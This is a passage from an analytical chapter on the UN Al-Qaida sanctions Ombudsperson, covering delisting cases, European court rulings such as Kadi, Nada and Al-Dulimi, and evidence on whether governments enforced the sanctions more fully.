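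The group's leader came off the list first, then the group, and its fundraiser last, almost a year after the leader. A simple explanation for this order is that governments needed to deal with al-Sharaa and had no comparable reason to hurry for al-Ajmi. Differences in how dangerous they were do not easily explain it.

Removing al-Sharaa may still have been right. The sanctions exist to prevent terrorism, and if the leader of an armed group becomes the head of a government that promises to fight terrorism, the threat may have changed. An Ombudsperson assessing present circumstances might have reached the same result. But the Council did not have to show its reasoning to an independent reviewer, and its members' public statements were largely about Syria's future rather than the evidence on the two men.

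People with powerful backers could also use this route before 2009. Aden and Abdi Abdulaziz Ali were delisted in 2002 because the United States changed its mind. The Ombudsperson mainly helps people no government cares enough about to sponsor. Chekkouri's petition took 14 months, which is slow compared with how a president was treated, but he did not need any government to take up his case.

### The Taliban list and the focal point

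The best comparison would be between two groups on the same list, only one of which could petition the Ombudsperson. The Council came close to creating these conditions in June 2011, when it moved the Taliban entries to a separate list and made the focal point responsible for their delisting requests again.

By 5 March 2024, almost 13 years later, the focal point had received four delisting requests from petitioners on the Taliban list and had processed three (United Nations, 2024). None of the three had led to a removal through the focal point, although the Committee responsible had delisted one of the petitioners at a government's request while the petitioner's own request was pending. By the end of that month, the Ombudsperson's petitioners had won 70 of 100 decided cases, the United Nations reported.

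Having an Ombudsperson accounts for only part of this large difference. The Taliban list was meant to support peace talks in Afghanistan, and the Council told its committee to give due regard to people who met the Afghan government's conditions for reconciliation. A Taliban member seeking removal therefore had good reason to go through the Afghan government instead of writing to the UN. The Taliban have been the government in Kabul since August 2021, and their senior figures are more likely to negotiate over sanctions as a group than to apply individually. The number of requests is also so small that even one success would have noticeably changed the comparison.

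Other lists served by the focal point show how much depends on the conflict behind the sanctions. The figures are also from March 2024.

| List | Requests received | Requests processed | People removed | People who stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia (since dissolved) | 35 | 35 | 11 | 7 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 12 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Libya | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Taliban | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

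The last two columns do not add up to the number of requests because they count people, some of whom applied more than once or came off the list another way. On the Liberian list, 11 of 18 people came off through the focal point, which is not far below the Ombudsperson's success rate. Liberia's civil war was over, and governments had less and less reason to keep the sanctions. The Council eventually ended them, which removed two more people whose requests were still open. In the Congo, where the fighting continued, one person came off and eight stayed on.

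A list can therefore shrink without an Ombudsperson when the Council loses interest in the conflict. But the focal point could not help anyone a committee member still wanted to sanction.

The low number of requests may reflect this. The focal point had received 124 requests since it opened, 25 of them from the 1267 list before the Ombudsperson took over, which leaves 99 from all the other lists together. By then the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 from the 1267 list alone, in less time. The 1267 list was longer than most, which accounts for some of the difference, but people are also more likely to apply if they expect someone to read their answer.

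Names on the other lists can stay there for a long time. The Iraq committee listed Munir al-Qubaysi in April 2004 and removed him in December 2025, more than 21 years later. The United Nations' *Security Council 1518 Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry from Its Sanctions List* (2025) gives his details and the date but doesn't explain why he was removed.

### Why the office still serves only one list

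Governments that favour fairer procedures have long wanted independent review for the other lists too. At a seminar held by the European Union and the UN in April 2024, Malanjum set out what he saw as the minimum requirements for due process in sanctions. The next month, he briefed the Group of Like-minded States on independent review for the other lists.

The main argument against extending the office to other sanctions lists is that most of them serve a negotiation. The Council may freeze a militia leader's money to push him into a peace agreement and offer to release it if he signs. If an Ombudsperson found too little evidence against him, the Council would lose that leverage, possibly during the talks. Nobody was negotiating a settlement with Al-Qaida, so the Council gave up less by letting someone else judge who belonged on that list. The treatment of the Taliban fits this explanation,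 because the Council took their cases away from the Ombudsperson as soon as governments saw them as people to negotiate with.

The argument is reasonable for people who really do lead militias. It is much weaker for someone who says the committee has the wrong man, because a person with no militia has nothing to offer in a negotiation, and keeping him on the list puts no pressure on anyone who does. The grounds for inclusion on these lists, such as breaking an arms embargo or attacking civilians, are also matters of fact that an independent reviewer could examine in much the same way as an alleged link to Al-Qaida.

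The permanent members have a simpler reason to resist. On the other lists, each can still quietly block a removal in committee, and an Ombudsperson with the same powers would force them to take the dispute to the Council. They accepted this for the 1267 list under heavy pressure from European courts. The other lists have led to fewer cases in those courts, although one about the Iraq list, *Al-Dulimi*, reached the European Court of Human Rights. The UN's cash shortage is another obstacle.

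In July 2024 the Council adopted a compromise, resolution 2744, which lets the focal point gather information about a delisting request and deal directly with the petitioner. This brings the focal point somewhat closer to the Ombudsperson's original role under resolution 1904. But the Council did not extend reverse consensus to the focal point's work, so one member of the relevant committee can still keep a name on the list.

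People who petition the focal point may wait longer for that change than people who petitioned the Ombudsperson did, because no group of courts is currently threatening to stop the sanctions on Libya or the Congo.

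## How courts judged the list after the Ombudsperson was created

After the Security Council created the Ombudsperson, governments defending the sanctions in court could argue that listed people could now ask the UN for an independent review. European judges considered this argument several times between 2010 and 2016 and never accepted the office as a substitute for a court.

### The General Court in 2010

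Kadi sued again in February 2009, three months after the European Commission put him back on the EU's list. The EU's lower court, by then called the General Court, ruled in his favour on 30 September 2010. Prost had started work as Ombudsperson only that summer and could not yet make recommendations.

The General Court held that the Ombudsperson's office "cannot be equated with the provision of an effective judicial procedure", as quoted in a later judgment on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. It reasoned mainly that the Security Council had not set up an independent body that could decide disputes about a listing, that removal still required consensus in the Committee, and that the designating State controlled how much of the evidence the petitioner saw. That State could even withhold its identity from the petitioner.

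The Security Council largely addressed the point about consensus nine months later by introducing reverse consensus, but it did much less about the other two points.

The General Court said it would review the EU's freezes in full "at the very least, so long as" the UN procedure clearly failed to offer effective judicial protection. *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos, 2013) links this reasoning to the *Solange* rulings ("as long as" in German). In the first, in 1974, Germany's constitutional court said it would check European law against German basic rights for as long as Europe lacked adequate protection of its own. It stopped doing so in 1986, once it was satisfied that Europe had improved. The General Court's wording gave the UN a similar reason to improve its procedure, although "at the very least" left the judges free to continue their review even if it did.

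The judges also doubted whether a freeze that had lasted almost ten years was still a temporary precaution. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the institution that includes both EU courts, they concluded that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights of defence "only in the most formal and superficial sense". The Commission had asked for his comments but considered itself bound by whatever the Committee had decided.

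In a note to member governments, EU Monitor's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), the EU Council's lawyers observed that the judges had not addressed what the ruling meant for the EU's relations with the Committee. This was a serious practical problem because the Commission had no evidence against Kadi apart from the Committee's narrative summary. The Commission, the EU Council and Britain all appealed.

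### Nada v. Switzerland

Youssef Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by a Swiss canton. Switzerland enforced the UN travel ban, so he could rarely leave the enclave to see family or friends. On 12 September 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Switzerland had violated his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. According to ECHR Blog (2012), the judges thought Switzerland should have taken his unusual situation into account when it applied the sanctions.

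Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of Nada in May 2005, but the Committee did not remove him from the list until 23 September 2009, shortly after Switzerland sent it a letter from the prosecutors. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* quotes the judges' view that he might have been removed sooner if Switzerland had reported the outcome promptly.

Nada was delisted about three months before the Security Council created the Ombudsperson, so his case could not test the office, but it did affect the list's legal position. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, took the *Nada* ruling to mean that national courts must review a listing fully if the UN offers no effective judicial review. He thought it would reach further than the EU rulings because it applied to all 47 countries then in the Council of Europe, including Britain, France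 and Russia, which were permanent members of the Security Council. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) reproduces much of his analysis.

### Kadi comes off the list and still wins

The Committee removed Kadi from the 1267 list on 5 October 2012, after reviewing his petition with Prost's report. Eleven days later, the EU's highest court heard the appeals in his second case.

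Thirteen other member States backed the appeals. They included Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, which had all belonged to the group that campaigned for fairer procedures at the UN. The governments called the Ombudsperson "a decisive new departure" and pointed out that a delisting no longer needed the Committee's unanimous consent. Kadi's lawyers replied that the Ombudsperson's recommendations were not binding, that a permanent member could still veto a delisting in the Security Council, and that she could not make governments cooperate. They also cited her first report, from January 2011, in which she had drawn attention to her lack of access to classified information.

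The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeals in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* on 18 July 2013. It dealt with the Ombudsperson in a single sentence, holding that despite the improvements, the UN's procedures did not give a listed person "the guarantee of effective judicial protection".

The Court of Justice based this finding on *Nada*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had endorsed an assessment by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. But the Swiss court had ruled in November 2007, two years before the Ombudsperson's office existed. The Court of Justice did not explain why the procedure was still inadequate after the introduction of reverse consensus, the biggest change since that ruling.

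The judges made a better argument in the next paragraph, where they said that effective judicial protection must allow a person to obtain a court's declaration that the listing was unlawful, and an annulment that treats the listing as though it had never existed. This can restore the person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation. An Ombudsperson who asks only whether a listing is justified today cannot provide such a declaration or annulment, however independent she is and however often the Committee follows her advice.

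### What the EU has to prove

The 2013 judgment set out how EU judges should examine a freeze based on the UN list. Before the case reaches court, the EU authority has to send the person the narrative summary and consider the reply carefully and impartially. If that reply raises doubts, the authority may need to ask the Committee, and through it the designating State, for more information. The judges then work through these steps:

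1. They check whether each reason in the summary is detailed and specific. They disregard any reason too vague for the person to answer.
2. They ask the EU authority, where necessary, for evidence to support the remaining reasons, including confidential evidence. The authority must show that a reason is well founded, and the person does not have to disprove it. The authority need not produce everything, only enough to support the reason.
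3. If the authority produces nothing, they decide on the basis of the summary, the person's answer and the authority's reply. They disregard any reason that this material does not establish.
4. If the authority produces secret evidence, it cannot withhold it from the judges, who decide whether security or foreign relations justify withholding it from the person. If they find no such justification and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they ignore it.
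5. If secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.
6. They uphold the freeze if at least one reason is specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own. Otherwise they annul it.

The Court of Justice's ruling was in some respects easier on governments than the General Court's 2010 ruling. The General Court had treated the failure to give Kadi the underlying evidence as a violation in itself. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the Commission could not disclose evidence it had never received. It also accepted that a reason for listing someone may rest on suspicion, as long as the authority can justify the suspicion if that person challenges it.

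The judges did not base either concession on the Ombudsperson's existence. Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, had recommended that it go much further and review the merits only lightly, partly because the UN's own procedure had improved. The Court did not follow his advice.

### The bank in Sarajevo

Kadi's narrative summary contained five reasons for listing him. One concerned Depositna Banka, a Sarajevo bank in which he was a major shareholder. According to the summary, people "may have" met there to plan an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia.

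The General Court had considered this allegation too vague to answer. The Court of Justice found it specific enough because it named the bank and described the alleged plot, so the allegation passed the first step.

Kadi replied that he had bought into the bank after the Bosnian war because he expected reconstruction to bring business. The summary noted that another suspect, Shafiq Al-Ayadi, had held Kadi's shares for him. Kadi explained that Bosnian law required a local nominee and that Al-Ayadi was a Bosnian citizen. He cited reports by international auditors and by a financial analyst working for a Swiss magistrate, and said that none suggested the bank had financed terrorism. He also said that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him, and argued that they would have done so if they had suspected a plot at a bank he partly owned against a target in their country.

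The Commission replied that the allegation partly supported its view that Kadi had used his position for more than ordinary business. But it produced no evidence that any planning meeting had taken place, so the judges held that this reason could not justify the freeze.

If the United States had let the Commission submit an intelligence report on the meetings, the outcome might have been different. The judges would have read it and decided whether its source needed protection. Kadi might then have received a summary with the approximate dates and the names of those present, which he could have tried to rebut. The judges could still have upheld the freeze without showing him the full report.

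The other four reasons also failed. One, an allegation that unnamed companies in Albania had passed money to unnamed extremists, was too vague. Two more, about a charity Kadi had helped to found, had no supporting evidence.

The last concerned Kadi's decision to hire Al-Ayadi in 1992 on the recommendation of an alleged Al-Qaida financier. The judges thought this might have justified the original EU listing, but said it was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 without further evidence. Their reasoning resembles the Ombudsperson's focus on the present, except that they judged the position in 2008, while Prost judged it in 2012.

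### Two rulings about the same man

The EU was slow to apply these principles. Hani El Sayyed Elsebai Yusef, an Egyptian living in London, complained that the Commission had still not properly reviewed his listing. In March 2014, more than five years after the Court of Justice's first Kadi judgment, the General Court agreed, calling the Commission's review "formal and artificial in nature". The European Court of Human Rights later recorded that the Commission had still regarded itself as strictly bound by the Committee's findings.

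He also sued in Britain, under the spelling Youssef. Britain had placed a hold on the proposal to list him but lifted it in 2005, and the Committee then added his name. He argued that the Foreign Secretary should not have agreed to a listing that other governments might have based on evidence obtained through torture. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim in January 2016. It held that the Foreign Secretary could rely on his own untainted information and did not have to investigate what other members had relied on.

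*Youssef* is poor evidence of what British judges thought of the Ombudsperson, because it concerned one government's vote in the Committee four years before the office existed. Its contrast with the EU rulings therefore may not mean that British judges had become more relaxed about the list.

### Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland

Khalaf Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, according to the Security Council. In April 2004 the separate committee for Iraq listed him and Montana Management, a Panamanian company he managed. He asked that committee to remove him and offered to give evidence in person, but nothing came of the offer. In November 2006 Switzerland ordered about 270 million Swiss francs belonging to him and the company to be confiscated, for transfer to a fund for Iraq's reconstruction.

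When he appealed, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court checked only that the names were on the list and that the assets were theirs. The European Court of Human Rights held in June 2016, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated their right of access to a court.

Switzerland, supported by Britain and France, had argued that Article 103 of the UN Charter left it no choice. The majority held that the Security Council must say so clearly if it wants to exclude review by national courts, and that the Iraq resolution contained no such statement. The judges therefore saw no conflict between the Charter and human rights law, and did not have to decide which prevailed.

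The majority held that a national court must at least make sure that a listing is not arbitrary. The court must be able to obtain "sufficiently precise information", in confidence if necessary, and if it cannot, that is itself a strong sign that the listing is arbitrary. This test is less demanding than the one in *Kadi*, which requires the authority to substantiate at least one reason for the freeze.

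Al-Dulimi could not petition the Ombudsperson, whose mandate did not cover the Iraq list. He could use only the focal point, and the majority found that this could not replace review by a court or even partly make up for its absence. In a separate opinion by Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, four judges who agreed with the result saw an "abyssal difference" between the two procedures and said that the Ombudsperson provided basic procedural guarantees. But they stressed that the Committee and the Security Council still had the power to decide.

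These four judges also worried that governments could take someone off the 1267 list and then put them on a list with weaker safeguards. The Ombudsperson could do nothing about the second listing.

### Is the office an effective remedy?

Those who say the Ombudsperson is not an effective judicial remedy rely mainly on the office's place in the UN system, where it makes recommendations to a political committee and cannot award compensation. Emmerson added that a body lacks the appearance of independence if politicians can overturn its decisions, even if they never do. He recommended that the Committee accept the Ombudsperson's reports as final and that the UN rename the office the "Independent Designations Adjudicator".

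Defenders of the office point out that the Committee has consistently followed the Ombudsperson's recommendations, and that the Ombudsperson can see intelligence that governments do not show to courts. EU judges in Kadi's case had only the narrative summary and his reply to it. Emmerson conceded that review by national courts was not an adequate substitute for due process at the UN, because the evidence often belongs to another government.

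The disagreement is partly about what a remedy should achieve, as Kadi's case shows. His delisting in October 2012 ended the UN sanctions on him in every country. The July 2013 judgment covered only an EU regulation, and the freeze had already ended by then. But unlike the delisting, the judgment established publicly that the EU had acted unlawfully and that none of the five allegations justified its freeze.

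The critics are right about the legal question, because a court must be able to make binding decisions and a record of unbroken compliance does not give the Ombudsperson that power. The four judges in *Al-Dulimi* also noticed that, despite that record, a government could keep information from the Ombudsperson and show it privately to other Committee members, who could then oppose a delisting on grounds that neither she nor the petitioner had examined.

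For a person who mainly wants to use a bank account or visit family abroad, the Ombudsperson is probably more useful than any single court. Winning in the EU courts in Luxembourg leaves the person on the UN list, so countries outside the EU still have to apply the sanctions. Someone who wants an official finding that the listing was wrong has to go to court, and may have to apply to the Ombudsperson as well.

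### What changed in the courts

None of these courts examined a freeze less closely because of the Ombudsperson. Bot's advice was the closest any of the cases came to that. The European Court of Human Rights adopted a fairly light test in *Al-Dulimi*, but that case concerned a list with no Ombudsperson, and the court justified the test by the need to balance human rights against international security.

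Delisting did not always end a lawsuit either. After the Committee delisted another man, Abdulbasit Abdulrahim, the General Court closed his case because it thought he had nothing left to gain. In May 2013 the Court of Justice overturned that decision and held that he still had an interest in clearing his name. It cited this ruling in Kadi's case two months later.

It is harder to tell whether challenges became rarer. Nada and Al-Dulimi took their cases to Strasbourg in 2008, Kadi began his second case in 2009, and Yusef sued the Commission in 2010, all before the 2011 reform. This timing is consistent with a fall in new cases afterwards. A fall is plausible because many of the people who came off the list in the office's early years would probably otherwise have had a good chance in court.

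However, four prominent cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and a case begun in 2012 could have taken years to produce a major ruling. A yearly count of new lawsuits would be better evidence, but even a clear fall would not show why fewer people were suing. Some may have preferred the Ombudsperson, and others may have run out of money or given up.

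## Whether governments applied the sanctions more fully

Besides their legal case, the governments that campaigned for an Ombudsperson argued that a fairer review would improve compliance, because officials who consider the 1267 list unfair will propose fewer names and enforce the sanctions less carefully. There is good evidence that doubts about fairness made some governments reluctant to cooperate before 2009. It is much harder to show that the Ombudsperson changed their behaviour, because the UN publishes no consistent figures for most of what governments do to apply the sanctions.

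### Complaints and weak enforcement before 2009

In May 2009 Switzerland and Liechtenstein warned that governments hesitated to propose names because a listing might cause legal problems at home and prove impossible to reverse. The Monitoring Team reported that some governments held names back for fear of lawsuits, and that others ignored the sanctions because they doubted the measures were effective or legitimate.

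*Patterns of Implementation* (Cortright 2009) collected many of these warnings and then checked whether governments were doing less to apply the sanctions. Sweden, Finland and Belgium, three of the like-minded States, helped pay for the study. The study's main measure was the number of names the Committee added each year for links to Al-Qaida.

| Year | Names added | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
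| 2001 | 123 | 0 |
| 2002 | 53 | 7 |
| 2003 | 77 | 0 |
| 2004 | 44 | 1 |
| 2005 | 32 | 0 |
| 2006 | 24 | 3 |
| 2007 | 7 | 14 |
| 2008 | 32 | 3 |
| 2009 (to 13 December) | 7 | 10 |

Additions to the list fell steeply, and experts told Cortright that some governments no longer wanted to propose anyone. But the first listings may have covered the most important targets, and governments had since killed or captured many fighters. One proposal could also change a year's total. In 2008, nine of the 32 new names were a single Philippine group and its members.

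Cortright compared the 1267 list with the sanctions on Iran and North Korea. People on those lists had no independent review either, yet the Council's members added 22 names to the Iran list in 2006, 28 in 2007 and 25 in 2008. These additions would be hard to explain if governments had lost faith in UN listings generally. Cortright thought they showed that the Council now gave nuclear weapons a much higher priority than terrorism. But the additions do not rule out a problem specific to the 1267 list, which European judges had criticised most.

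Enforcement was also poor, often for reasons unrelated to fairness. According to the United Nations, the Committee's chairman, Thomas Mayr-Harting, said in July 2009 that about a third of the 513 names on the sanctions list lacked basic information such as a full name or date of birth. Banks need such details to identify whose accounts to freeze. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assessed 18 countries in 2004–05 and found that all had weaknesses in freezing terrorist assets.

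In the first two years of the travel ban, governments reported stopping no listed people at their borders. They later reported a few stops, but all were cases of mistaken identity. Yusaf Ahmed Ali, the last of the three Swedes listed with Al Barakaat to come off the list, could travel freely across European borders while listed. Sweden faithfully enforced the asset freeze but evidently not the travel ban, which does little in areas without border checks.

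The figures for frozen money are even less informative. Reported assets fell from $93.4 million in January 2006 to $85 million in November 2007, partly because one State found that money it had frozen did not belong to a listed party. Some Taliban assets had also gone to the new Afghan government. The Monitoring Team's ninth and tenth reports gave no total, and governments had told the team that they did not think they had to report freezes.

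Cortright concluded that concerns about fairness may have added to governments' doubts but were not the main cause of weak compliance. This finding was somewhat inconvenient for the ministries that paid for the study, which makes it more credible. Some UN officials told him the lawsuits were a good sign, because nobody would pay lawyers to fight a freeze that had no effect.

### The Swiss motion to stop applying the sanctions

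Dick Marty, a Swiss senator and former prosecutor, proposed a motion requiring Switzerland to stop applying the Security Council's counter-terrorism sanctions to anyone whose case no judicial authority had examined within three years. The government would also have to inform the Council, according to Swissinfo's *Senator Marty explains opposition to blacklists*. Marty was responding to the case of Youssef Nada, the banker whom the Swiss travel ban had confined to a tiny Italian enclave.

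The Swiss Senate adopted the motion unanimously in September 2009, and the lower house followed by 79 votes to 31 in March 2010 (Ammann, Flückiger and Schnyder 2025, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). The government opposed it. The foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, told the lower house that the sanctions bound all UN members and that the UN had reformed its delisting procedures the year before (Geiser, *Opt-outs sought from UN terror blacklists*). She was already citing the reform as a reason to keep complying before the first Ombudsperson had started work.

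Switzerland does not seem to have carried out the threat. From 2013 to 2024, parliament repeatedly extended the deadline for acting on the motion, which left the threat in place without forcing the government to break with the UN. In 2022, Senator Thomas Minder proposed dropping the motion because he saw no hope that the government could implement it as parliament had intended. The Senate voted 21 to 16 to keep it.

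Marty and other Swiss politicians believed the motion had worked. Marty said in 2010 that the UN had removed a few names because of it. Nada came off the list about two weeks after the Senate's vote, but the Committee had also just received a Swiss letter reporting that prosecutors had closed his case. In 2019 another senator, Filippo Lombardi, counted the creation of the Ombudsperson among the motion's successes. The Senate's vote may have added to the pressure on the Security Council. But the lower house had not yet voted when the Council created the office, and the like-minded States had been pushing for reform since 2008.

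It is also uncertain whether the Ombudsperson kept Switzerland from ending the sanctions. Swiss politicians praised the office, but in 2020 Damian Müller, speaking for the Senate's foreign affairs committee, said the motion had largely achieved its aim because of a European Court of Human Rights ruling. The ruling required Swiss courts to check listings for arbitrariness, so listed people could now go to a judge. Two years later, Sibel Arslan told the lower house that the Ombudsperson's work was successful but the UN's procedures still had gaps.

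The government had opposed the motion from the start. It also wanted a seat on the Security Council, which Marty thought made it unwilling to defy the Council. It would probably have kept applying the sanctions even without an Ombudsperson, although parliament might have pressed it harder to stop.

### What the figures allow

The UN Security Council's *Twelfth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Implementation Monitoring Team* (2012) gives the first detailed account of compliance after the 2011 reform. The table compares its figures, and some later ones, with Cortright's and with Biersteker and Eckert's.

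| Measure | Before the Ombudsperson | Afterwards | Consistent series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People added to the list | 20 a year on average, 2004–2009 | About 12 a year, March 2012 to January 2023 | Roughly, but the later figure is an estimate |
| Reported frozen assets | $93.4 million in January 2006, $85 million in November 2007 | No comparable total | No |
| National laws on freezing assets | Weaknesses in all 18 countries assessed, 2004–05 | 16 of 162 States rated compliant or largely compliant by March 2012 | No, because the samples and ratings differ |
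| Listed people stopped at borders | No confirmed case reported by May 2009 | None reported from February 2011 to March 2012 | Roughly |
| Court challenges | More than 30 in all by October 2009, about half still active | Eight recent or pending cases by those still listed, March 2012 | No |

The later estimate of new names comes from the Committee's entry numbers. An Indonesian listed in March 2012 is number 305, and a man listed in January 2023 is number 433. If the Committee numbers people in order, it added about 128 in just under eleven years. That is a lower yearly rate than the average for 2004–2009, even though the later period includes the rise of ISIL.

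Whether the Committee added more names after the office was created depends on the year used for comparison. It added 31 people in 2008, before the office existed, and seven in 2009. Between February 2011 and March 2012, it added 20 people and three groups. A supporter of the Ombudsperson could call this a recovery from 2009, but it was still below the 2008 figure.

Listings are also an imperfect measure of governments' willingness to cooperate. The published totals leave out proposals that the Committee rejected and names that governments considered but never submitted. A fairer procedure might even reduce listings, because a government that expects an independent reviewer to examine its evidence has less reason to propose a weak case.

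**National laws.** The 2012 ratings came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators rated 16 States compliant or largely compliant with its rule on freezing terrorist assets, 64 partly compliant and 82 non-compliant. Some of these evaluations may date from before 2009, so the totals cannot show what changed after the Council created the Ombudsperson.

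Compliance was weakest in Africa, where 27 of the 33 States evaluated were non-compliant and the other six only partly compliant. The only State in the world with the top rating was Britain, whose Supreme Court had overturned the government's sanctions Orders in 2010. The courts that objected most strongly to the list were in countries with relatively strong legal systems. Many of the least compliant countries had no legal means of freezing money quickly outside a criminal case, and a better UN delisting procedure would not give them one.

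The Monitoring Team's 2012 list of lawsuits also includes cases by people who had come off the sanctions list. The EU's General Court had dismissed or closed five of those cases, one because the applicant had died. Delisting may therefore have spared governments some litigation, though Abdulbasit Abdulrahim later won the right to continue his case. The list of lawsuits omits the case Hani El Sayyed Elsebai Yusef brought against the European Commission in 2010, so it is incomplete and cannot show how much litigation declined.

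A listed person who obeys the law still has to buy food and pay rent, so a government that enforces the freeze strictly should often notify the Committee that it intends to exempt money for basic expenses. In 2012 the Monitoring Team found that most States where listed people lived appeared to ignore this procedure. According to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), only six States had submitted exemption requests since 2022. Their 25 requests concerned 11 people on a list of 254.

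Some listed people are fighters in places no government controls, and they would not apply for an exemption to pay rent. But the Monitoring Team concluded from the size of the gap that States were not using the exemptions properly. Either some governments were releasing money without telling the Committee, or they were not freezing it. The problem had lasted through more than a decade of independent review.

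### What officials say

The Monitoring Team gave the Ombudsperson much of the credit for settling the argument about fairness. In 2012 it called the office "highly effective" and noted that, for the first time in several years, due process was not the main focus of its report. It told the Committee that governments now had "little justification" for blaming incomplete compliance on unfairness. In 2025 it again said that the office strengthened the sanctions' legitimacy and credibility.

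The Monitoring Team, which made these statements, advises the Committee and wants States to enforce its sanctions, so it has a reason to present the fairness problem as solved. But it also visits many governments and probably hears more of their complaints than outsiders do. The International Peace Institute (2012), a research organisation, still described legal concerns about listing and delisting as a critical challenge to States' willingness to enforce the sanctions.

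The Monitoring Team's account also makes it harder to argue that fairness restored compliance. Even after the team thought the main objection had lost its force, it named lax implementation as one of the two primary challenges. In the team's view, governments found freezing assets difficult and the benefits unclear, but did not lack the political will to do it. The team believed they would do more if they saw the sanctions working.

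The like-minded States also have an interest, because they campaigned for the office. Their 2009 warning about reluctant governments supported that campaign, and Swiss ministers who have praised the office since then were partly praising their own diplomacy. In 2020 Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, welcomed the office as an achievement but said its powers and institutional position were still inadequate. None of these statements identifies a government that began to propose names or freeze more money because of the Ombudsperson.

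### What fair process is for

Better compliance is only one reason to want a fair procedure. In *The Power of Process* (2016), a book about Security Council sanctions, the international lawyer Devika Hovell distinguishes three purposes of fair process: making decisions more accurate, respecting the dignity of the people they affect, and serving the wider public interest in how an institution uses its power.

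Each purpose may affect compliance in a different way. A more accurate list helps banks directly, because they waste less time on the wrong people. Treating petitioners with respect matters greatly to them, but may make little difference to a finance ministry in a country with few listed residents. The public interest is the purpose most likely to influence parliaments and judges, who have to accept a decision without knowing all the evidence. Marty's motion was largely about the public interest, since senators could vote for it without believing that everyone on the list was innocent.

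If Hovell is right, the office could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on enforcement, because removing a wrongly listed person is a benefit in itself. However, that benefit is not evidence that governments enforce the remaining listings better.

The most direct way to find out would be to ask the officials who propose names and freeze accounts. Cortright's interviews did some of this, but his study came out in the same month that the Security Council created the office. No later survey seems to have put similar questions to governments and compared the answers. In 2012 the Monitoring Team recommended interviewing listed and delisted people about how the sanctions had affected them, because counts of frozen assets and new names were often misleading. In 2025 it was still planning to develop better measures of the sanctions' impact.

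### Other explanations for what changed

Al-Qaida's decline could explain why governments proposed fewer names in the office's early years. US forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, weeks before the Security Council introduced reverse consensus, and several other leaders died soon afterwards. With fewer prominent targets, governments might have proposed fewer people however fair the procedure was. The rise of ISIL then gave them new targets, so any increase in listings after 2014 would be weak evidence that the Ombudsperson had an effect.

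Pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) explains any improvement in national laws better than the Ombudsperson's work does. The FATF evaluates whether a country can freeze terrorist assets without delay and publicly names countries with serious deficiencies, while the Ombudsperson has no role in national legislation. A government that passes a new freezing law after a bad evaluation may be concerned about its banks' reputation rather than the rights of people on the 1267 list.

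Some of the list's practical problems also shrank through work that did not depend on the Ombudsperson. The review that the Security Council ordered in 2008 reduced the number of people named on the Al-Qaida list without adequate identifying information from 77 to 36, which would have made the sanctions easier to enforce.

Political interests can outweigh the rules. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the Monitoring Team recorded 19 trips by Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and his interior minister, both still subject to the travel ban. In seven cases, nobody submitted a formal exemption request in line with the Committee's guidelines. Governments had strong reasons to meet Syria's new leaders, and a fairer delisting procedure would not have changed those reasons.

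### The shortage of new listings

On 4 February 2026, France told the Security Council that the Committee had made only one new designation in three years, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026). Denmark, which had chaired the Committee in 2025, warned that the list could lose its effect if it did not reflect the current terrorist leadership. The Monitoring Team counted two designations since 2023, probably because it included one from January 2023.

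The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) shows that the threat remained. It describes groups gaining territory in West Africa, and the team said it was concerned about the lack of new listings. Since 2022, the team's previous reports had named 123 unlisted people and groups that governments considered involved in terrorism. One was Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, who had become a senior figure in ISIL's global leadership. He was still unlisted in February 2026, and Nigerian and US forces killed him that May.

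A belief that drone strikes and military operations matter more than freezing bank accounts might explain part of this shortage. The Committee's consensus rule might also explain part of it, although the members agreed in March 2026 to add two Iraqis accused of involvement in ISIL's finances. Neither Al-Qaida's decline nor a lack of suitable names can explain the shortage.

Committee members could not agree on whether to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group in Pakistan that claimed responsibility for a large attack in January. China and Pakistan asked the Committee to list the group and its Majeed Brigade. In June, media outlets reported that France, Britain and the United States had placed a hold on the request, citing insufficient evidence of links to ISIL or Al-Qaida.

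This could reflect higher standards. In 2001 the Committee accepted American proposals with hardly any questions, but now three permanent members were asking for evidence of the link that the listing criteria require. An Ombudsperson would ask for the same evidence if the group petitioned for removal, so the members may have become more careful partly because they expected such a review.

But Committee members could place holds long before the office existed, and sometimes did so because the evidence was poor. The dispute also set three Western powers against China and Pakistan, at a time when China was accusing other Council members of double standards on terrorism. Panama said designations should follow technical rather than political criteria, which suggests it thought politics was playing a part. Without seeing the evidence China and Pakistan submitted, outsiders cannot tell whether the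 Western members' objection was sound or mainly political.

The hold also shows why a low number of listings need not mean that governments have stopped cooperating. China and Pakistan wanted to use the list, and France complained that the Committee was adding too few names while reportedly helping to block this one. The members disagreed about whom to list, and the Ombudsperson's procedure begins only after they agree on a listing.

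### How far the Ombudsperson affected compliance

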